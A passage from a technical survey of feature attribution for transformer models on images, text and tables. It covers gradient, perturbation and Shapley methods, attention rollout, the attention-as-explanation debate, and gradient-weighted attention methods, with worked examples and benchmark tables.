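# Transformer-based feature attribution for images, text and tables

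## What an importance score is and how it can be computed

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input a number, its attribution, that expresses how much the part contributed to the output. The parts can be patches of an image, words of a sentence or columns of a table. Developers use attributions to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, and people who act on a prediction, such as doctors reading a scan, can use them to decide how much to trust it. Feature attribution is older than the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many image classifiers, but transformers make new methods possible. Attribution methods can use the explicit weights that a transformer computes between the parts of its input, and a transformer can itself learn to produce attributions for another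 model.

In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko ran the image classifier ResNet50 on a photograph of several sheep, and it also detected a cow. The attribution map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, while the map for "sheep" highlighted only white ones. They suspected that the training data contained few black sheep. For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) trained a model to predict what kind of answer a question calls for. The words "how many" sensibly received high scores when the model predicted a number. But the name "charles", in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, received credit for the prediction that the answer would be yes or no, even though a name shouldn't indicate that kind of answer. For a table, suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 31% risk of default when the average applicant has 20%. An attribution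 might credit existing debts with +15 percentage points, income with −6 and the age of the account with +2. These scores add up to the applicant's 11-point difference from the average.

An attribution always compares the prediction with something, here the average applicant. Sundararajan and colleagues write the comparison into their definition. For a model $f$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, an attribution is a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $f(x)$ relative to $x'$. Many methods also require the numbers to account for the whole difference, a property known as completeness:

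$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Scores that satisfy completeness can still divide the total in many ways. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method rests on assumptions about what it means for a part to be absent. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on the same predictions, in which the median rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5.

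### Inside a transformer encoder

A transformer processes a list of tokens, each a vector of typically a few hundred numbers. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) describes the usual arrangement for images, in which a vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, making 196 tokens. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colors, or 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns these into the token's vector.

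For text, a tokenizer splits the sentence into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word stays whole, while a rare one breaks up, so "unremarkable" might become "un", "remark" and "able". The model then looks up a learned vector for each piece. To get one score per word, we have to combine the scores of its pieces, usually by adding them.

There are two ways to turn a table into tokens. The first makes each cell a token. The model multiplies a number by a learned vector for its column and gives each category its own vector. The second makes a whole row one token, which suits models that compare a new row with labeled example rows. A cell token corresponds to one feature of one row, but a row token mixes all the row's features, so attention between row tokens can at best show which rows mattered, not which columns.

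Attention by itself ignores order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The model therefore needs position information for each token, and often gets it by adding a learned vector for the token's place in the sentence or patch grid. Table columns have no meaningful order, so a vector that identifies the column serves a similar purpose. Many encoders also add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the input and whose final vector goes to the output layer. A ViT that splits an image into 196 patches and adds a class token processes 197 tokens.

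The tokens exchange information through self-attention. Let $z$ be the matrix with one row per token. A learned matrix $U$ maps every token to a query, a key and a value, and the queries and keys determine how much of each value every token receives:

$$(Q, K, V) = zU, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

Here $h$ is the length of a query. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the sum of the row's exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Token $i$ uses the weights in row $i$ of $A$ to average the values of all tokens, including its own. A layer runs several such operations, or heads, in parallel and combines their outputs with another learned matrix.

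Around the attention sit two further devices. A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, so that a token keeps what it already carried. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Writing LN for the normalization, MSA for the multi-head attention and MLP for a small network that transforms every token separately, one block of a ViT computes

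$$u = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = u + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(u))$$

BERT, a text encoder, normalizes after each addition instead. In both cases, the matrix $A$ covers only part of the computation. Information also travels along the residual connections, and the values and the MLP change its content. A token with a large attention weight can therefore have little effect on the prediction.

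### Gradient methods

The plain gradient method scores each input number by the derivative of the output with respect to it, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which is how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly. In text, each token is represented by a vector, so the method gives one derivative per entry. A further step, such as taking the length of the vector of derivatives, reduces these to one score per token.

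Gradients can understate a feature's importance where the model's output has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only input and is responsible for the entire output. Sarpong and Commey give a smoother example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034.

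Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs this by collecting gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the smooth example, the integral recovers the full 0.993. The scores are complete in general, because integrating a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral. Comparing the total of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ shows whether there were enough points.

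The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline for images and vectors of zeros for text. Zero vectors correspond to no actual word, but they say these work because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the effect of the baseline with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input receives a score of ½, while with a baseline of (1, 0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results are valid because they compare the point with different baselines, but this makes a heatmap hard to interpret when it is published without its baseline.

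Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of the input. It was designed for convolutional networks, older image models whose layers hold a stack of feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each a grid of numbers over the picture. For each map it averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of the grid, and it uses these averages as weights:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

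The result is a coarse map of the regions that favor the class. It is not complete, and it discards negative evidence. To apply the method to a ViT, one drops the class token and arranges the patch tokens back into their grid, so that each dimension of the token vectors gives one feature map. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) had to take these maps from the start of the last block in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 attribution methods. The output layer of their ViT uses only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last block don't affect the output and have no gradient.

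### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods remove parts of the input, run the target model again and record its output, so they need no access to its internals. A coalition $S$ is the set of parts that stay, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those parts are present.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each part in turn and scores it by how much the output falls. Suppose a sentiment model outputs a positive number for favorable text, and for the text "not bad" and its parts it gives $v(\text{nothing}) = 0$, $v(\text{not}) = -0.2$, $v(\text{bad}) = -0.8$ and $v(\text{both}) = 0.4$. Removing "not" lowers the output from 0.4 to −0.8, so "not" scores 1.2. Removing "bad" lowers it from 0.4 to −0.2, so "bad" scores 0.6. The scores add up to 1.8, although the output is only 0.4, because the favorable reading needs both words and leave-one-out credits each of them with their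 joint effect.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. It averages a part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could arrive. For a set $N$ of $d$ parts,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before part $i$. Two words have two possible orders. "Not" changes the output by −0.2 when it comes first and by 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2 when it comes after "bad", for an average of 0.5. "Bad" changes the output by −0.8 when it comes first and by 0.6 when it comes second, for an average of −0.1. The two values sum to 0.4, as they should, and "bad" now counts slightly against the favorable reading.

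Shapley values are appealing partly because they are the only scores that satisfy three properties, as *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows for explanations of the form $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if not. The scores must add up to the model's output, an absent part must score zero, and if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the part's score must not fall.

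The theorem does not make Shapley values the only reasonable choice. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the number that limits the result, while the Shapley value gives each number ½. They call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

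The theorem also does not settle what $v(S)$ is, because most models cannot take an input with missing features. One can paint an image patch gray, blur it, or replace a word with a neutral token. In a transformer, one can also mask attention to a token so that the other tokens get no information from it. For tables, the usual approach is to fill in values from other rows, but researchers disagree about how to choose those rows. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Taking the number of rooms from random rows will sometimes create a very large house with one room. Taking it only from houses of similar size avoids that, but then a column that the model never uses can receive credit for being correlated with one that it does use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues favor random replacement because the alternative confuses association with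 cause, while Aas and colleagues oppose it because it queries the model on data that never occur. The two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in real tables.

LIME approximates the target model around one input with a linear model. It switches parts on and off at random, runs the target model on each variant and fits the scores $\phi_i$ by weighted regression:

$$\min_{g} \sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(v(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

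The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for variants close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee describe switching a word off as setting its count to zero. In images, the parts are superpixels, irregular patches that follow the picture's contours. Switching one off replaces its color with the average color of its neighbors.

LIME's weights are a matter of judgment, and Lundberg and Lee show that its usual settings do not yield Shapley values. They also derive the weights that do. With no penalty, and for a variant that keeps $k$ of the $d$ parts, the weight has to be

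$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d - k)}$$

This method, called KernelSHAP, gives infinite weight to the empty and full inputs, so $g$ must match the model exactly on those two. Among four parts, a coalition of one or three has weight 0.25 and a coalition of two has 0.125, so nearly empty and nearly full inputs count more. For "not bad", the method minimizes $(-0.2 - \phi_{\text{not}})^2 + (-0.8 - \phi_{\text{bad}})^2$ subject to the scores summing to 0.4. The solution is again 0.5 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". With more parts, KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of using them all, so its scores are estimates.

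RISE, the method behind the sheep example, skips the regression. It multiplies the image $x$ by many random masks $M_1, \dots, M_n$ and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{n\,\mathbb{E}(M)} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x \odot M_j)\, M_j(i)$$

Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $M_j(i)$ is the value of mask $j$ at pixel $i$, and $\mathbb{E}(M)$ corrects for how often a pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask as a 7 × 7 grid, keep each cell with probability ½ and smoothly enlarge the grid to the size of the picture. Masking single pixels would need far more samples and can change a classifier's output erratically. RISE scores are not complete. Applied to all four coalitions of "not bad", the formula gives scores of 0.1 and −0.2, which rank the words as the Shapley values do but do not sum to 0.4.

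The methods differ enormously in how often they run the target model for one explanation.

| Method | Runs of the target model | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Sarpong and Commey |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 of each, and up to 1,000 for a translation model | Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Leave-one-out | 197 forward passes for 196 patches | one per patch, plus the full image |
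| LIME | 1,000 forward passes | setting used by Petsiuk and colleagues |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 forward passes, depending on the network | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| KernelSHAP | over 100,000 forward passes to converge on a ViT | Covert and colleagues |
| Exact Shapley values | about 10⁵⁹ forward passes for 196 patches | 2¹⁹⁶ coalitions |

These results do not come from a single comparison on one model. LIME and KernelSHAP can stop earlier and return a rougher answer, and Petsiuk and colleagues concede that some RISE maps remain noisy even after thousands of masks. The computation needed for Shapley values depends mainly on the number of parts. A table with 12 columns has only 4,096 coalitions, so a computer can go through them all, but with 20 parts there are about a million.

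### Judging a set of scores

An attribution can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the target model depends on, or by its plausibility, which is how well it matches what people consider important. The two are easy to confuse. Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of a car on a road. If the classifier recognizes the car partly by the road, a faithful map has to highlight the road, but a test that compares the map with a hand-drawn box around the car would lower its score for doing so.

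To measure faithfulness without human judgment, they proposed two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the parts in order of their scores, highest first, and tracks the model's output. If the scores are faithful, the output should collapse early. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the parts in the same order, and the output should then rise early. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write both as averages over the $N$ steps. With $T_k$ for the $k$ highest-scored parts and $v$ as before,

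$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} v(T_k)$$

where $N \setminus T_k$ is the input without those parts. A low deletion score is good, and so is a high insertion score.

Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for an image of four patches. A good attribution ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and removing them in that order lowers the output to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The deletion score is the average of these outputs, 0.20. A bad attribution ranks the patches in the opposite order, and removing D, C, B and A gives 0.85, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, an average of 0.56. The insertion score is the average output as patches are added to an empty image, starting with the highest ranked. If removed patches look the same in both tests, the insertion scores follow from the outputs above, because adding patches in one order produces the same images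 as removing them in the opposite order. The good attribution gives 0.5, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, an average of 0.76, and the bad one averages 0.40.

In practice, the insertion and deletion tests often replace removed parts differently. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image, because a classifier can mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion they use a constant color, since a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. With ResNet50 on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, RISE reached a deletion score of 0.108 against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.677. Methods that work by masking images have some advantage in these tests, and researchers disagree about whether such tests measure faithfulness at all.

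Both tests use only the ranking of the scores, so an attribution that gives patch A nearly all the credit does as well as one that puts A barely ahead of B. Faithfulness correlation takes the sizes of the scores into account. It removes many random subsets of the parts and computes the correlation, across subsets, between the sum of a subset's scores and the fall in the output when that subset is removed.

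Most methods designed for transformers try to avoid the choice between gradients, which take little compute, and perturbations, which take a lot. Some compute the scores from the target model itself, by combining its attention weights with gradients or passing the prediction back through its layers, which takes only a pass or two. Others train a separate network, called a learned explainer, which needs many runs of the target model during training but then produces all the scores in one forward pass. Schinagl and colleagues call this the least explored approach to explaining existing image models. A third group builds the scores into the predictor, so that its output is a sum of one number per feature. Such a model produces an explanation with each prediction, but it must be designed this way from the start.

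## Reading scores from attention weights: rollout and gradient weighting

A transformer computes attention weights for every prediction, so using them as attributions takes the least extra computation. For a classifier with a class token, this means averaging the last layer's attention matrix over its heads and taking the class token's row as the scores. But by the last layer, a token no longer represents only its own patch or word, because every earlier layer has mixed in information from other tokens. If the class token attends mostly to token 5, the information it receives may have come from token 9.

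### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer $l$ into one matrix $W_l$, mixes that matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the results through all $L$ layers:

$$\bar A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \bar A_L\, \bar A_{L-1} \cdots \bar A_1$$

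The class token's row of $R$ contains the scores. The identity matrix stands for the residual connection. If we ignore everything except the attention weights and this connection, the new vectors are $(W_l + I)$ times the old ones. Halving $W_l + I$ makes each of its rows add up to 1 again.

Take a model with two layers, a class token and two patches. After mixing, the first layer has these rows for the class token, patch 1 and patch 2:

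$$\bar A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the class token's mixed row is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Rollout multiplies this row by the first matrix:

$$0.5\,(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1) + 0.5\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.4) = (0.3,\ 0.45,\ 0.25)$$

The last layer alone gives patch 2 a score of 0, but rollout gives it 0.25. Of that, 0.20 comes through patch 1, which took 0.4 of its content from patch 2 in the first layer. The other 0.05 comes through the class token, which had already attended to patch 2 a little. To get a map of the image, we drop the class token's own score of 0.3 and keep the two patch scores.

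In general, rollout multiplies the weights along each path from the class token down to an input token and adds the products. Abnar and Zuidema also tried a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from the class token to each input token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, patch 1 gets 0.8 and patch 2 gets 0.5. Attention flow is much slower because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

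They tested both on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, which depends on one noun, such as "key" in "the key to the cabinets". For 2,000 sentences, they compared the scores with a leave-one-out test that replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, but the first layer's raw attention reached 0.69. Rollout and flow had little advantage over raw attention in DistilBERT, a compact pretrained version of BERT. On 100 sentences from a sentiment task, the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

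### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing over whether attention weights explain predictions. The argument began with older models, mainly recurrent networks called LSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions before a single attention layer averages the resulting vectors. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed two conditions for the weights to be a faithful explanation: they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

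To check the first condition, they computed rank correlations between attention weights and gradients on classification, question-answering and inference tasks. The average correlation was 0.37 on IMDb movie reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey or baseball. Attention weights had similarly low correlations with leave-one-out scores, although gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other. When they replaced the LSTM encoder with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. We would expect this if mixing is the problem, because an LSTM's vector for one word also carries information about its neighbors.

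For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste". They found very different weights, concentrated on "was", that left the model's output at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either word is misleading. Abnar and Zuidema report that Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, similarly found that attention weights need not match the importance of the input tokens.

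Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace had replaced only the attention weights, using random shuffling and an automated search that treated each text separately, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a binary classifier reduces a review of about 179 words to one number, so many different weightings are bound to give the same result. They saw attention as one of several possible explanations.

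They ran four experiments of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the model to weight all words equally. For telling world news from business news, its F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) only fell from 0.964 to 0.960. For detecting diabetes in hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On the news task, shuffled weights therefore prove little, because the model hardly needs attention in the first place.
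- **Retraining.** They trained the model again from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary naturally. The weights were stable for short movie-review sentences. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, which makes the alternative weights found there less surprising.
- **Guiding a simpler model.** They gave the LSTM's weights to a network that sees each word in isolation. On IMDb this network reached an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights.
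- **Training an adversary.** They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. Such models exist, but their weights differed less from the original than those from the text-by-text search did. Used as a guide on IMDb, they gave an F1 score of only 0.700. On a task about types of anemia, however, they worked as well as the original weights, with 0.932 against 0.931.

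The reply rebuts the claim that attention weights are arbitrary. If a different model can use them to classify texts better, they must contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show that the original model's prediction depended on those words, and the low correlations that both sides accept suggest that it often didn't. Attention weights may therefore be useful as part of an attribution method, even though they are unreliable by themselves.

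### Weighting by class gradients

Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the value vectors and the MLPs. Its scores are never negative, so evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it. Rollout also ignores the model's output, so for a picture of a cat and a dog, it produces the same map whether we ask about "cat" or "dog".

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, addressed these problems by bringing in the gradient of the class score. Their method works as follows:

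1. Choose a class $c$ with score $y_c$. It need not be the class that the model predicted.
2. Run one backward pass to get $\nabla A_l = \partial y_c / \partial A_l$, the gradient of the score with respect to every attention weight in every layer.
3. Compute a relevance $R_l$ for each attention weight by dividing the class's output among the inputs of each layer, from the last layer to the first. Rescaling along the way keeps the total constant, a property called conservation.
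4. Multiply gradient and relevance entry by entry, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads.
5. Add the identity matrix, multiply through the layers as in rollout, and read the class token's row.

With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, $\mathbb{E}_h$ for the average over heads and $(\cdot)^+$ for setting negative numbers to zero, the last two steps are

$$\bar A_l = I + \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A_l \odot R_l)^+\bigr], \qquad C = \bar A_L\, \bar A_{L-1} \cdots \bar A_1$$

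For an image, the patch scores go back into their grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the picture.

The gradient makes the map specific to a class, and the reason is easy to see within one attention head. The head's output for token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o_i}$$

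The first factor is the vector that token $j$ passes on. The second is the direction in which token $i$'s output would have to move to raise the score of class $c$, given the later layers. The gradient is positive if the two point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.5 each to a cat patch with value vector (2, −1) and a dog patch with value vector (−1, 2). The first entry of the output is the "cat" score and the second is the "dog" score. For "cat", the gradients are 2 and −1. If we multiply them by the attention weights and drop the negative product, the cat patch gets 1 and the dog patch gets 0. For "dog", the scores are reversed. Attention alone gives both patches 0.5 for either class. This example uses attention weights in place of the relevance $R_l$, as does GenAtt, a simpler method that the same researchers published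 in 2021. GenAtt also handles models that combine images and text.

Chefer and colleagues evaluated the full method on a ViT, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They masked pixels in order of score, once from the highest, as in the deletion test, and once from the lowest, and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve each time. They also compared the maps with hand-drawn object outlines in 4,276 images, dividing the area of overlap by the area of the union.

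| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Overlap with object outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
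| One layer near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

All figures are percentages. The full method was best on all three measures, though it led rollout by about three points when masking the highest scores first and one point when masking the lowest first. Its lead was larger in the last column, but that column measures plausibility, since a model may not use the whole object. The version that uses only the last layer also beat rollout on two of the three measures, so most of the benefit comes from combining gradients with relevance and little from tracing the scores through the layers. In pictures with two objects, only the full method and Grad-CAM gave a different map for each class.

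### Accounting for the rest of the block

Another group of methods works forward through the network without gradients. Like rollout, they build a matrix for each layer, but they account for more of the transformer block than just its attention weights. GlobEnc, introduced for text models by Modarressi and colleagues in 2022, splits each token's output vector into the parts that came from each input vector and uses the sizes of these parts. A large attention weight on a tiny value vector therefore has little effect. Rollout then combines the matrices across layers.

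In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested whether such methods also work on images. They used three vision transformers, two trained on ImageNet and one on X-rays of bones, and removed patches from the input instead of painting over them. Most of the forward methods did worse than GenAtt. One cause was that multiplying through the layers can shrink the scores almost to zero. GlobEnc had this problem on one ImageNet model but not the other. ALTI, a related method that sets negative entries to zero, lost nearly its whole map on one model and did worse there than a random ranking.

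DecompX, a successor to GlobEnc, avoids this multiplication by carrying the separate parts of each vector all the way to the output. It had a different problem: its maps were noisy when it started from the first layers and became much clearer when it started later. Mehri and colleagues therefore proposed to run an attribution method from several starting layers and add up the maps. Let $f_l$ be the part of the model from layer $l$ onward, $x_l$ the tokens that enter it, and $a$ any attribution method. With layers numbered from 0,

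$$\mathrm{PLUS} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} a(f_l, x_l), \qquad \mathrm{SkipPLUS} = \sum_{l=\lceil L/2 \rceil}^{L-1} a(f_l, x_l)$$

In a model with 12 layers, SkipPLUS ignores the first six starting points. DecompX with SkipPLUS outperformed every other method tested, except on the insertion tests for one model, where it came close to the best. But SkipPLUS scores tokens in the middle of the network and assigns those scores to the patches where the tokens started, even though the tokens have already exchanged information. Rollout was meant to avoid assuming that a token still represents its original patch. The results suggest that for these vision models, the error from this assumption is smaller than the noise from the early layers.

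### Attention paths in tables

Tables often have many columns that describe the same thing, which can split the attribution among them. Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023), in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, therefore made each token a group of related columns. For a dataset on forest cover, they formed five groups by hand: general terrain, distances, hill shade, wilderness area and soil type. A learned matrix turns each group into a vector, and the model uses no position information. The attributions apply to whole groups, so they don't show which column within a group mattered.

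They first trained a transformer with two layers and four heads, then trained a student with four layers of one head each to imitate its predictions. With a single head, each layer has only one attention matrix, so there is no need to average. The student's attention weights form a graph that connects the groups from layer to layer. The method finds the path with the largest product of weights, and the group where this path begins is the explanation. To find a second group, it deletes that starting point and searches again. Rollout adds up all the paths, while this method keeps only the strongest one. In the earlier two-patch example, the strongest path to patch 1 has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the strongest path to patch 2 has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

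The original transformer predicted well, with an F1 score of 0.969 on forest cover compared with 0.973 for XGBoost, a standard tree-based method. The evidence for the explanations is weaker. Treviño Gavito and colleagues compared them with last-layer attention, gradients and SHAP, the Shapley framework that includes KernelSHAP. The path method's top two groups included at least one of each other method's top two for more than 75% of the samples on average. But two random pairs from five groups share a member 70% of the time, and this rises to 83% for their network-intrusion dataset, which has four groups. On a private dataset with eight groups, where agreement by chance is rarer, the path method's top group usually differed from the other methods' choices.

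They also noted that soil type clearly separates some forest classes and that only the two attention methods picked it out. But this separation is a property of the data, and a model might predict those classes from other columns. They did not remove the chosen groups to see whether the predictions changed. Even if the explanations are faithful, they describe the student, which may reach the same predictions as the original model in a different way.

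### Combining attention with Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Some researchers have tried to give attention scores a firmer theoretical basis. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, used them to define a game for Shapley values. They multiply each attention weight by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, and average the products over all layers and heads to get a matrix $M$. In their simplest game, the value of a coalition $S$ is the sum of its members' entries in the class token's row:

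$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} M_{\mathrm{CLS},\,i}$$

Token $i$ adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is $M_{\mathrm{CLS},\,i}$. As Eggen and colleagues acknowledge, the Shapley formula changes at most the scale here. Their other games add up the interactions between pairs of tokens in the coalition, which gives new scores. The model is not run on partial inputs in any of these games, so the Shapley properties hold for the matrix $M$, not for the model.

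They compared the methods on BERT models for three text tasks: SST-2 (sentences from movie reviews), IMDb (full reviews) and AG News (news topics). The measure below, comprehensiveness, is based on how far the output falls when the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens are masked, so higher is better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention, class token's row | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
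| Attention × gradient, all rows (Grad-SAM) | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention × gradient, class token's row | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Attention × gradient, pairs of tokens | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The simplest game did best among the attention methods and was competitive with SHAP, although it needs only one forward and one backward pass. On IMDb it beat SHAP on this measure. In a complementary test that keeps only the top tokens, SHAP did better on all three datasets, though only slightly on SST-2. Grad-SAM uses the same products of attention and gradients as the simplest game but adds up all rows. Reading only the class token's row instead doubled the score on IMDb.

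Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, combined attention gradients with Integrated Gradients in a method called CA-LIG. It applies Integrated Gradients to the tokens entering every layer, whereas the ordinary version starts from the input. CA-LIG takes 50 steps per layer and sums the result over each token's entries, which gives one score per token and layer. It then normalizes these scores and uses them in place of the relevance $R_l$ in the method of Chefer and colleagues. Finally, it averages over the heads, adds the identity matrix, rescales the rows and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

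Unlike the earlier method, CA-LIG keeps negative products so that the final map can show evidence against the class. This doesn't always work, because a negative token score times a negative attention gradient is positive. Multiplying matrices with mixed signs can cause the same problem in later layers. The final scores also lose the completeness of Integrated Gradients, since normalization and multiplication change their total.

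On images, CA-LIG scored 0.617 on insertion and 0.215 on deletion, compared with 0.567 and 0.237 for the method of Chefer and colleagues and 0.473 and 0.346 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. On movie reviews, CA-LIG's top tokens matched the passages people had marked as reasons more closely than the top tokens from rollout, Integrated Gradients and other baselines did. This second result concerns plausibility, so the main evidence for faithfulness comes from the image tests, which Mersha and Kalita describe as limited.

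They also traced one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing", through a 12-layer BERT model. The relevance scores rose sharply in the middle layers and again at the end, while average attention to the class token stayed fairly stable. In this case, attention weights alone would not have shown most of the change. However, with 12 layers and 50 steps, CA-LIG needs about 600 forward and backward passes for one explanation, so it loses most of the speed that made attention weights attractive.

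## AttnLRP and HiLRP: passing the prediction back layer by layer

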